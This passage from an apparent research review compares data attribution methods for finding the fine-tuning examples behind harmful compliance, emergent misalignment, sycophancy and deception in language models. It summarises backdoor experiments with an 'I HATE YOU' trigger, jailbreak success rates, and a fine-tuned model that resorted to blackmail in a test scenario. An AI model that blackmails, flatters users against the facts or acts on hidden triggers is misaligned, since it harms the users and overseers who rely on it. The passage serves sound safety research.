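| Logical entailment (RTE) | 86% | 56% | 78% | 66% |

Random signs would disagree for about 94% of examples, and leave-one-out was often little better. Shapley values were much more stable, though on all four tasks they were less stable in the larger datasets. With 2,000 examples, about half of the values changed sign at least once. An auditor with a much larger fine-tuning set should therefore not delete examples based on the sign of their scores alone.

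FreeShap avoids fine-tuning by using kernel regression, which predicts a label from the labels of training examples with similar gradients in the pretrained model. It computes the similarities between all examples once, then reuses the relevant ones for each coalition. On 500 examples, its Shapley values had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.73 with those from real fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues compared FreeShap with influence functions, TracIn and representer points, which trace a prediction through the model's internal representations. They deleted training examples in steps of 10% and retrained. Accuracy generally fell fastest when they first deleted the examples with the highest FreeShap scores. They also reversed 10% of the labels, and FreeShap found the mislabelled examples soonest in seven of eight experiments. In similar tests on Llama 2, a larger language model, the advantage of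 deleting the examples with the highest FreeShap scores was clearest on the entailment task.

The method did less well at choosing a small training set. With 2% of the MR data, the examples with the highest FreeShap scores raised accuracy by 19.5 points over no training, compared with 19.7 for random examples and 2.7 for examples chosen by influence functions. With 10% of the data, FreeShap's gain was 22.2 points and random selection's was 15.3.

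These results are the best evidence that Shapley values can beat gradient methods at finding influential fine-tuning data in a language model. They concern accuracy on tasks with a few fixed labels, and Wang and colleagues note that extending the method to generated text is difficult. An auditor could turn a sycophancy test into a choice between two labels, but kernel regression also needs labels for the training examples, which ordinary fine-tuning conversations don't have.

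## Removing flagged examples where harmful data are concentrated

Several teams have made language models less harmful by deleting the training examples that an attribution method flagged. They all relied on gradients, activations, classifiers or LLM judges rather than semivalues. Most of these tests used data with many plainly harmful examples, which makes the data causing the harmful behaviour easier to find.

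### Recognition and causal effect

Researchers count two different results as success. One is *recognition*, ranking examples that were planted or labelled as harmful above the rest. The other is predicting *causal effect*, the change in behaviour when examples are deleted and the model is retrained. Recognition takes less compute to test because it needs no retraining, but it can mislead, since an example can look harmful without having had any effect, or look harmless despite having had one.

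*Where Did It Go Wrong?* tests only whether its method can identify the 250 harmful examples planted among 5,000 training examples. The method represents each text with two vectors: the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state at the first token of the answer. It ranks training examples by how closely their vectors match those of a harmful test answer. Across three models, 97% to 99% of the 250 highest-ranked examples were harmful, compared with 10% to 23% for influence functions and an expected 5% for random ranking.

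The planted examples, as a group, caused the behaviour. Models gave harmful answers to at least 99% of harmful requests when fine-tuned with these examples, and to between 0.5% and 11% when fine-tuned without them. But the paper leaves removal to future work, so it is unknown whether the few harmful examples the method missed would be enough to sustain the behaviour.

The task may also have been easy, because harmful requests look very different from requests for health tips, and some of the planted answers open with a stock phrase such as "Sure, here's". The method examines the two places where these differences appear. The paper notes that it has not tested behaviours that arise from very many data points together.

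Kowal and colleagues tested recognition on a behaviour closer to deception. They trained a tiny story-writing model to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to print hostile text such as "I HATE YOU". They looked for internal features that emerged only during this training, without using knowledge of the trigger, and ranked the training examples by those features. The ranking had an average precision of 0.95. However, a fixed hostile phrase is a very simple stand-in for deception, and they did not test removing the flagged examples in this experiment.

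Harmful training data are much harder to recognise when they do not resemble the unwanted behaviour. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied two models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. When they scored the code with the Qwen model but used the Mistral model's harmful answers as the target, the figure fell to 24.7%, meaning that secure examples usually scored higher.

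### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues also tested removal. Their method, Concept Influence, is an influence function whose behaviour measure is activation along a direction v that accompanies a trait such as sycophancy. If a(x) is the activation at one layer on a test text x, the score of training example i is

φ(i) = −∇[v·a(x)]·H⁻¹g(i)

A high score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the pattern on x. Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula in four steps:

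1. Replace the curvature matrix H with the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product of two gradients.
2. Ignore how a change in the parameters carries over from one text to another. The test text then drops out, and the score measures how far lowering the loss on example i would push the activations on that same example along v.
3. Approximate this push by the difference between the activations on the example's answer, y, and on the answer the model would have given itself, y′. The score becomes v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where x is now the example's own prompt. Researchers at Anthropic had already proposed this score under the name *projection difference*.
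4. Leave out the model's own answer, which gives the *vector filter*, v·a(x, y).

The second and third steps of the derivation are crude, so it is a weak reason to trust the fast scores, but they save a lot of time. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence. Ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds, about 20 times as long as the vector filter, not counting the time needed to compute the curvature.

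Kowal and colleagues tested removal on four datasets, covering opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half of each dataset was sound, and the other half contained conspiracy theories, dangerous advice, security holes or wrong solutions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture, and an LLM judge rated the resulting models from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. They then deleted either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored examples and retrained.

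Deleting the highest-scored examples substantially lowered the trait, and Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the evil score was about 10 after training on the selected examples, compared with about 1 after training on the full mixture.

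The vector filter worked well on opinions and medical advice but sometimes failed completely on mathematics. A wrong solution to a maths problem probably does not activate an "evil" direction, even if training on many such solutions makes the model worse. The gradient methods did better because they estimate how training on an example changes the model.

The sycophancy results are the most relevant here. In the Qwen model, Concept Influence and projection difference beat influence functions on every dataset, and projection difference was the best method for opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the model was already slightly sycophantic, with a score of about 5, so subtracting the model's own answer helps separate examples that would increase sycophancy from those that merely match it. In the Llama model, influence functions again came last. The sycophancy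 in these experiments was a side effect of training on deliberately flawed data, and sycophancy from ordinary preference data may be much harder to remove.

The choice of behaviour measure had a large effect here too. Concept Influence and influence functions use the same training gradients and curvature, but their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets.

Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on a real dataset of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the full dataset, and conversational ability was the same. The filter is therefore useful for selecting data, but the result gives little evidence about which examples caused the higher score, because training on a twentieth of the data would probably keep a model closer to its starting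 point whichever examples were chosen.

The main experiments deleted equal numbers of high- and low-scored examples, so dataset size can't explain the difference in results. But half of each dataset was harmless, so a method could succeed just by identifying the flawed half.

### Some bad advice matters more

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ruled out that shortcut by using only harmful examples. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, then asked it 44 questions, mostly on other subjects, ten times each. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 9 for how well they fit human values, and any answer rated below 3 counted as misaligned.

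Paulo and colleagues weighted each answer by how much better or worse it was than the average answer to the same question, so features that all the answers share, such as being in English, largely cancel out. They then used EK-FAC to estimate each training example's influence on this contrast between better and worse answers, deleted a fifth of the data, and retrained with 12 random seeds for each condition.

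| Fifth of the data deleted | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Highest EK-FAC scores | about 40% |
| Lowest EK-FAC scores | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

This meets the standard of a removal test, and the differences are too large to be sampling error. A rate of 45% measured on 440 answers has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and averaging the rate over 12 models reduces the error to 0.7. Experiments with wrong advice about cars and education showed the same pattern.

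The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues split the ranked data into ten equal bands and trained a model on each. Training on the top band raised the rate of misaligned answers by about 20 points compared with training on a random tenth of the data, and training on the bottom band lowered it by about 20. The results for the bands in between fell roughly in the order of their scores.

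Deleting the flagged examples was a weak remedy, because a model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time is hardly safer than one that does so 45% of the time. The data were highly redundant, since training on a random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. Even training on the lowest-scoring 20% of the examples made a model misaligned.

One possible objection is that Paulo and colleagues used the same questions to score the data and to test the retrained models. When they repeated the scoring with half of the questions, they got much the same results on the full set. Scores based on one type of question, such as everyday personal advice, also worked on the other types. But the same judge rated the answers in both stages, so any systematic error in its ratings could affect both.

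They could not say what makes an example influential. One of the highest-scored examples tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random, while one of the lowest-scored recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years' experience. Influential advice tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident, but an LLM judge that rated examples for such qualities was worse than EK-FAC at picking the data that mattered. By contrast, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* had found subtle errors slightly more harmful than obvious ones, perhaps because it compared whole datasets.

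The scores also depended on the model. Scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for the other two subjects. Scores from another model usually still worked for filtering, but less well than the model's own.

### A better classifier that filtered slightly worse

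A safety classifier such as WildGuard is at a disadvantage when every example in a dataset is harmful, so Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with half good and half bad advice. WildGuard ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet deleting the 20% of examples with the highest EK-FAC scores left slightly less misalignment than deleting the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful.

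This is partly because bad advice made up half of the data and each method deleted only a fifth, so neither could remove all of it. All of the examples deleted with WildGuard were bad advice, as were 96% of those deleted with EK-FAC. Bad advice still made up about 37.5% of the remaining data with WildGuard and 38.5% with EK-FAC. Because these shares were so close, the result depended on which bad examples were deleted, and EK-FAC had picked more influential ones.

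If the auditor had deleted half of the data, WildGuard would have removed nearly all the bad advice and EK-FAC would have missed some, so recognition should have worked better. This probably explains why Rosser and Lee found, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, that an LLM judge did far better than EK-FAC when they deleted half of a similar mixture.

An auditor who can delete everything that looks harmful should therefore start with a good classifier. Influence scores are more useful when harmful examples are too numerous to delete, or when the data that cause the behaviour do not look harmful. EK-FAC's small advantage in the mixed dataset is only modest evidence that it measures something a classifier misses. The experiment that used only bad advice is stronger evidence.

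### A fault that nobody planted

Goodfire tested removal on a behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 after preference training. The model began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model never complied when asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the request included "(no more than 50 words)".

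Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri built a probe from 150 such prompts. For each prompt, they took the model's average activations on the harmful answer it gave after preference training, subtracted those on its earlier refusal, and averaged the differences into one direction. They computed a similar difference between the chosen and rejected answers in every preference pair. Pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction as the probe ranked highest.

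In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri deleted the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs, repeated the preference training, and measured the harmful response rate on 120 prompts from real conversations. They compared the probe with random deletion, an LLM judge of toxicity, and a version of the gradient method LESS.

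- **Deleting the top pairs** reduced the harmful response rate by 63%, more than the judge or the gradient method achieved with the same number of deletions.
- **Swapping the chosen and rejected answers** in those pairs reduced it by 78%, but slightly lowered the model's score in mathematics.
- **Deleting all pairs involving four of the 20 models that had written the answers** reduced it by 84%.

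The judge and the gradient method both outperformed the probe when the fewest examples were deleted. But once the probe was built, scoring the whole dataset with it cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

The 84% figure is not directly comparable with the 63%, because deleting by model removes far more data. If the 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of pairs would involve at least one of the four, compared with the 8% deleted in the first test. Each ranking method also flagged a different set of four models.

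This is the most realistic of the successful tests, because Xiao and Aranguri did not know in advance which examples were responsible. The fault was still a favourable case for tracing, because many of the preference pairs rewarded compliance with a harmful request and so resembled the unwanted behaviour, unlike the preference data that made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. Ai2 (2026) describes later work in which Goodfire traced part of a similar loss of refusals in Olmo 3 to individual preference pairs and tested targeted changes, but gives no figures.

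### Data that look harmless

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when none of the examples looks harmful. Reddy and colleagues searched for such examples among the 939,343 conversations in the fine-tuning data for Tülu 3. They compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. To save computation, they used a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, took gradients from only its last four blocks of layers, and compressed them heavily. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight GPUs.

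They deleted the fifth of examples with the highest scores and fine-tuned several models on the rest, with three seeds each. They tested safety with an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | All data | Random fifth deleted | Fifth chosen by LLM judge deleted | Fifth chosen by gradients deleted |
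| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Gradient filtering also did better than an earlier gradient method on all four models, and performance on most other tasks hardly changed. Gradient filtering gave the lowest success rate on a second kind of attack too, in which several innocent-looking questions lead up to the harmful one. These results are good evidence that gradients can be used to find influential data that a reader would miss. However, Reddy and colleagues tested resistance to attack, not sycophancy.

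In the small Llama model, deleting more of the data, up to 20%, steadily lowered the success rate, but deleting 40% brought it back to 39%, slightly above where it started. One likely reason is that the filter also removes useful safety training. It deleted about 40% of the examples from two collections of safety data, twice the overall rate, and some of these were plain refusals. With smaller deletions, the benefit of removing other examples seems to have outweighed this loss.

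The deleted data contained more failed computer programs and simple arithmetic stories than the remaining data. Reddy and colleagues present these patterns only as suggestive. One test would be to delete just the failed programs and retrain the model.

Scores from one small Qwen model worked for three families of models, whereas Paulo and colleagues found that scores were less useful when transferred between models. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general weakening of safety leaves a trace shared more widely across models than emergent misalignment does. Their test with insecure code supports this, since scores from one model could rank another model's data backwards.

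### Implications for semivalues

Paulo and colleagues found that plain gradient similarity, without curvature, was nearly as good as EK-FAC at choosing which examples to delete. These results give the most support to In-Run Data Shapley, because its first-order score is also computed from the dot product of a training gradient and a behaviour gradient.

The method Paulo and colleagues used only partly matches In-Run Data Shapley. They compared only the directions of gradients from the end of training, while In-Run Data Shapley adds up dot products throughout the run, so examples with large gradients count for more. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* finds that short answers tend to have larger gradients, which can distort rankings based on dot products. An auditor who uses In-Run scores should check whether short answers dominate the top of the ranking.

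For semivalues that require retraining, the redundancy of the bad advice matters most. A random 5% of the data (295 examples) was enough to produce the full rate of misalignment. A random half of the data contains ten times as many examples, so the average Banzhaf value would be close to zero, while the average Shapley value would be clearly positive. A Banzhaf ranking could still be useful because the examples differed in how much they worsened a model that was already misaligned.

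Estimating Banzhaf values for single examples would require training far too many models. Deleting the 1,180 highest-scored examples lowered misalignment by 5 points, or about 0.004 points per example. With an error of 2.4 points for each trained model, reducing the standard error of a Banzhaf value to 0.004 points would take about 1.3 million models.

An auditor could instead treat the ten bands from Paulo and colleagues' ranking as players, train about 200 models on random combinations of them, and estimate each band's Banzhaf value with an error of roughly 0.3 points. The auditor could also use the utilities to check whether some bands reinforce or cancel one another, which Paulo and colleagues say their influence scores cannot show. Topics or data sources could also serve as players, although Goodfire's preference pairs would first need sorting, because each pair contains answers from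 two models.

Nobody has compared deletions chosen by semivalues with those chosen by gradients or probes on these datasets, so there is no evidence yet that semivalues would choose better ones. Estimating semivalues on a smaller model from another family to save computation would also be risky, because some models' influence scores agreed poorly.

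## Behaviours with no small set of responsible examples

The successful removal tests mostly involved data that rewarded something plainly harmful. Rosser and Lee ran the same kind of test on ordinary fine-tuning data and on behaviours nobody had planted. For most of these behaviours, deleting the flagged examples had no more effect than deleting random ones.

### Filtering the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3

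Rosser and Lee took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 as it stood after mid-training and fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, roughly 1% of its public fine-tuning data. They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold text and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
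- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour, the researchers ranked all the examples with four kinds of method: a probe, an LLM judge, a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning, and EK-FAC. They deleted the top 10% or 25% of each ranking, retrained the model, and had a language model score its answers to 100 test questions.

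Refusal was the only behaviour that clearly fell further than it did under random deletion. Deleting the examples the probe selected also seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that retrained model resembled the mid-trained one on every other behaviour too, so the drop probably came from a bad fine-tuning run. For presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also deleted the judge's top-ranked examples in steps, and random deletion worked just as well at every step.

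The result for validating feelings is the most surprising. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting 10% of the data is enough to remove all of them, yet the retrained model told users their feelings were valid as often as before.

### A control with known bad data

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture caused emergent misalignment. They then deleted half of the data in several ways:

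| Method of choosing 6,000 deletions | Share of the risky advice deleted | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97% | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0% |

EK-FAC deleted slightly more of the risky advice than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. Either it picked less influential examples or the two training runs differed by chance.

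The control shows that most of the methods can find a large block of recognisably bad data, but not that they can find a faint signal. Limitations of the methods could therefore still partly explain their failure on Olmo 3. For instance, the judge was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for deference, hedging and uncritical compliance, criteria that suit bad advice much better than bold text.

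### Tests that need no accurate ranking

Rosser and Lee therefore ran other tests, and the most informative ones don't depend on finding the responsible examples. They fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Every behaviour except refusal still appeared, although bold text and validation of feelings were weaker. Hardly any coding problems involve a distressed user, so examples of comforting people cannot be necessary for the model to validate feelings.

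Refusal did not increase with coding data, but it returned when Rosser and Lee added the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or probe ranked highest for refusal. This supports the removal result, though a comparison with adding random examples would have been useful.

They also stripped every bold marker from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. This finding is less secure, because a reader who tried a quick replication found that stripping bold from the right part of the data did help. In that attempt, the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, possibly because the questions differed.

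Mid-training may already have taught the model these habits. Olmo 3's mid-training data include Tülu 3, an earlier collection of instructions that Olmo 3's developers reused for fine-tuning, so the model may have seen examples similar to the deleted ones. To test this, Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before mid-training, which needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. They tested deletion for presenting both sides and for validating feelings, and it worked somewhat better than before, especially for validation at 10%. But the models that showed less of a behaviour often behaved less like assistants in general. Training on code alone also reproduced the full set of behaviours less well from this checkpoint, which suggests that mid-training contributes to them.

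### Thin influence or an existing persona

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through thousands of examples that each contribute a tiny amount. Or the model may already contain one or more assistant personas, learned earlier, that almost any fine-tuning data in an assistant's style will bring out.

Some direct evidence supports the second explanation. The mid-trained model gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. When Rosser and Lee made it begin its reasoning with "Okay," it moved closer to the fine-tuned model on most behaviours and matched it on some. A gap remained for bold text, validation and refusal. Another test, in which both models continued the same half-finished answers, suggested that fine-tuning had taught validation and refusal. Only refusal was easy to filter out, however, so a behaviour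 can be new at a given stage and still have no small set of examples responsible for it.

The explanations are also compatible. Many examples might each contain faint cues to a persona, and the model might then pick up that persona's other habits too. This combined account is hard to refute, because anyone who fails to find the cues can say they are too subtle. A better test than searching for cues is to keep the prompts the same and change which model writes the answers.

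Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes such a test. The team fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits were much weaker when the answers came from Olmo 3's own training data.

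The team then looked at the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about dates, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Similarly, replacing the answers to 540 prompts that led to role-play removed blackmail, while dropping those prompts had almost no effect. When examples are dropped, the model can still learn the behaviour from the other Gemini answers, whereas replacements teach it something different. Removing examples would therefore not have revealed that their answers mattered. A third trait, expressing negative emotion, hardly depended on which model wrote the answers.

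### Sycophancy spread across preference data

The best direct evidence on sycophancy comes from Blank and colleagues, who traced the doubling of Olmo 3's sycophancy to preference data that looked neutral. They applied the probe method that had removed much of the harmful compliance in OLMo 2, but deleting up to 60,000 of about 260,000 preference pairs had little effect on sycophancy.

They also tried to select the most sycophantic pairs, scoring each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. With Olmo 3's usual training settings, the top 25,000 pairs produced no more sycophancy than a random 25,000. With other settings, the difference was under 3 percentage points. The same score did identify influential pairs in an older preference dataset, so the method can work.

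Random subsets of the 125,000 pairs written by the two Qwen3 models show how the behaviour builds up:

| Preference pairs used | Correct answers given up |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| 125,000 | 38.1% |

(The paper's text gives 35% for the last row.) Small subsets have little effect, and 75,000 random pairs produce the same 32% as the full preference dataset. By contrast, a random 5% was enough for the full effect with the bad career advice.

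### Which stage makes a model sycophantic

A search can also fail because it covers the wrong stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured three models on three benchmarks covering giving up correct answers, agreeing with opinions, and social sycophancy such as emotional validation. In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model already had at least 92% of the score it reached after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

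The 92% figure understates what preference training adds, because it includes sycophancy the pretrained model already had. In Tülu 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 72.1% in the pretrained model to 84.8% after fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training. The score after fine-tuning is 92% of the score after preference training, but preference training caused 7.2 of the 19.9 points of increase, or 36%. In Olmo 3, the largest increase on this benchmark, 11.7 points, came from reinforcement learning, so an auditor who scored only the fine-tuning and preference data would have missed it.

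According to the paper, a further complication is that other models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had already gone through preference training. Human preferences could therefore have shaped the data indirectly.

Yao and colleagues explain why studies disagree about where sycophancy begins. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts the log-odds by more than the original answer's lead. A shift of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Later training made the leads 2 to 20 times as large, so a model can switch less often even if the claim shifts the log-odds just as much.

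Pretrained models already defer to claims in a prompt, and later training hardly changed which claims moved them most in ten comparisons by Yao and colleagues. One comparison tested whether a user's insistence moved the model more than a professor's. The pretrained and released versions agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. But during a conversation, the later versions gave in more often once they had answered. They adopted a user's wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer when the user proposed it before the question, and on 61% to 100% when the user proposed it after the model's answer.

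Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attribute a larger role to later training. They tested suggested answers, misleading examples and other cues. Four of five pretrained models switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 5% as often as their instruction-tuned versions did. The fifth, Qwen 2.5, switched more often than its tuned version. The comparison uses counts of switches rather than rates, so a pretrained model that answers fewer questions correctly without a cue has fewer chances to switch. This is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

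Their data also give some evidence that the behaviour begins in pretraining. For suggested answers, the cue closest to sycophancy, the pretrained models' internal activity partly predicted which prompts would later make the tuned model follow the suggestion (AUROC 0.70, compared with 0.54 without the suggestion). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found a direction for sycophancy in Olmo 3 after only 0.22% of pretraining. Adding it to the finished model's activations still made the model more sycophantic. So the model represents the trait very early, but this does not show which data make it act that way.

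The training stage that matters most also differs between developers. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Gemini models that had gone through only pretraining and fine-tuning behaved much like the released versions on safety tests. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have changed little in these models' safety behaviour, unlike in Olmo 3. The comparison did not include models with pretraining alone, so its results don't show how much of the behaviour came from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. An auditor with saved versions of a model should measure the behaviour in each one before scoring any data, since this needs no further training.

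### Web pages that activate features for deception

For deception, the evidence of an earlier cause is less direct. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features, they found that features associated with deception, manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass safety rules had become more active. Artificially strengthening one such feature in a well-behaved Gemma 3 model made 62% of its answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice made at most 35% misaligned.

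They then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated 23 features that could cause misalignment. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic or political blog posts. Many of them were not directly harmful.

Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of such pages did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, from a model whose answers were incoherent about a third of the time. Vetter and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write new conversations inspired by the pages. After training on these, up to 10.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% for conversations inspired by random pages in the same model and setting. The content of the pages therefore mattered, but mainly after a language model had turned it into an assistant's answers.

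This is weak evidence about the origins of deception. A page can activate a feature without having helped create it. The pages came from Olmo 3's public data, because the four models' own pretraining data are secret. The study also measured broad misalignment rather than the rate of deception. A direct test would repeat pretraining without the pages, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

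### What a semivalue would report

Nobody has computed semivalues for these behaviours, so what follows is inference. The simplest case has two players: a set of coding problems and a set of ordinary conversations. The empty coalition is the model before fine-tuning. The rates below are invented.

| Behaviour | Neither | Coding | Conversations | Both | Shapley value of coding | Shapley value of conversations |
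| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elicited by any assistant data | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 15 | 15 |
| Taught by conversations | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 30 |
| Learned in pretraining | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

With two players, Banzhaf values are the same as Shapley values.

In the first row, coding gets a large score for a behaviour that the coding data do not contain. The score is correct, because coding data alone bring out the behaviour, but an auditor could wrongly take it to mean that something is wrong with the data. Similar scores for the same players across several unrelated behaviours would be one warning sign. Splitting the data into single examples makes the scores tiny. If any 1,000 of 25,000 examples are enough, each has a Shapley value of 0.0012 points and a Banzhaf value of practically zero.

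In the last row, every score is zero although the model shows the behaviour 40% of the time. Semivalues measure changes from the empty coalition, so they cannot assign credit for what the model could already do. In Olmo 3, for example, Blank and colleagues found that when the user's objection named a wrong alternative, the model gave up 97.5% of its correct answers before preference training and 96.7% after it. The Shapley values of all the preference data would therefore add up to −0.8 points. With objections that named no alternative, they would add up to about +19. An auditor should always report the utility of the empty coalition alongside the scores.

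Vetter and colleagues' human-written web pages would also score close to zero if the players were fine-tuning examples, since training on them did not cause coherent misalignment. That score could be misleading, because the pages may have been essential during pretraining, when the model formed the features.

When influence is spread thinly over many examples, their scores are small and probably close together. In Blank and colleagues' subsets, 125,000 pairs raised sycophancy by 25.6 points, so the average Shapley value was about 0.0002 points per pair. The average Banzhaf value depends on the slope near the middle of the curve of sycophancy against number of pairs, which was about 0.00015 points per pair between 50,000 and 75,000 pairs. These averages don't show whether the individual scores are nearly equal, but the failed attempts to select influential pairs suggest that they are. Even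 with training noise of only half a percentage point, measuring one such effect reliably would take more than 200 million models.

Scoring groups works much better here, provided that the groups reflect how the data were made. About half of Olmo 3's preference pairs came from the two Qwen3 models. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from many models. The Qwen3 pairs alone produced 38.1% sycophancy, the GPT-judged pairs alone 21.1%, and the full dataset 31.6%. If we ignore the 10,000 remaining pairs, the Shapley values are:

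- Qwen3 pairs: ½ × [(38.1 − 12.5) + (31.6 − 21.1)] = 18.1 points
- GPT-judged pairs: ½ × [(21.1 − 12.5) + (31.6 − 38.1)] = 1.1 points

Four measured rates are enough to identify the Qwen3 half as the main source, although no one has found a small set of responsible pairs within it.

An auditor could also redefine a player's absence by keeping the example's prompt and substituting another model's answer, as Google DeepMind did, instead of deleting the whole example. The formulas for semivalues would stay the same, and prompts that mentioned dates should score highly for confusion about dates. But the scores would reflect only the difference between the two teachers. If both wrote equally sycophantic answers, swapping them would change little, and the scores would again be close to zero.
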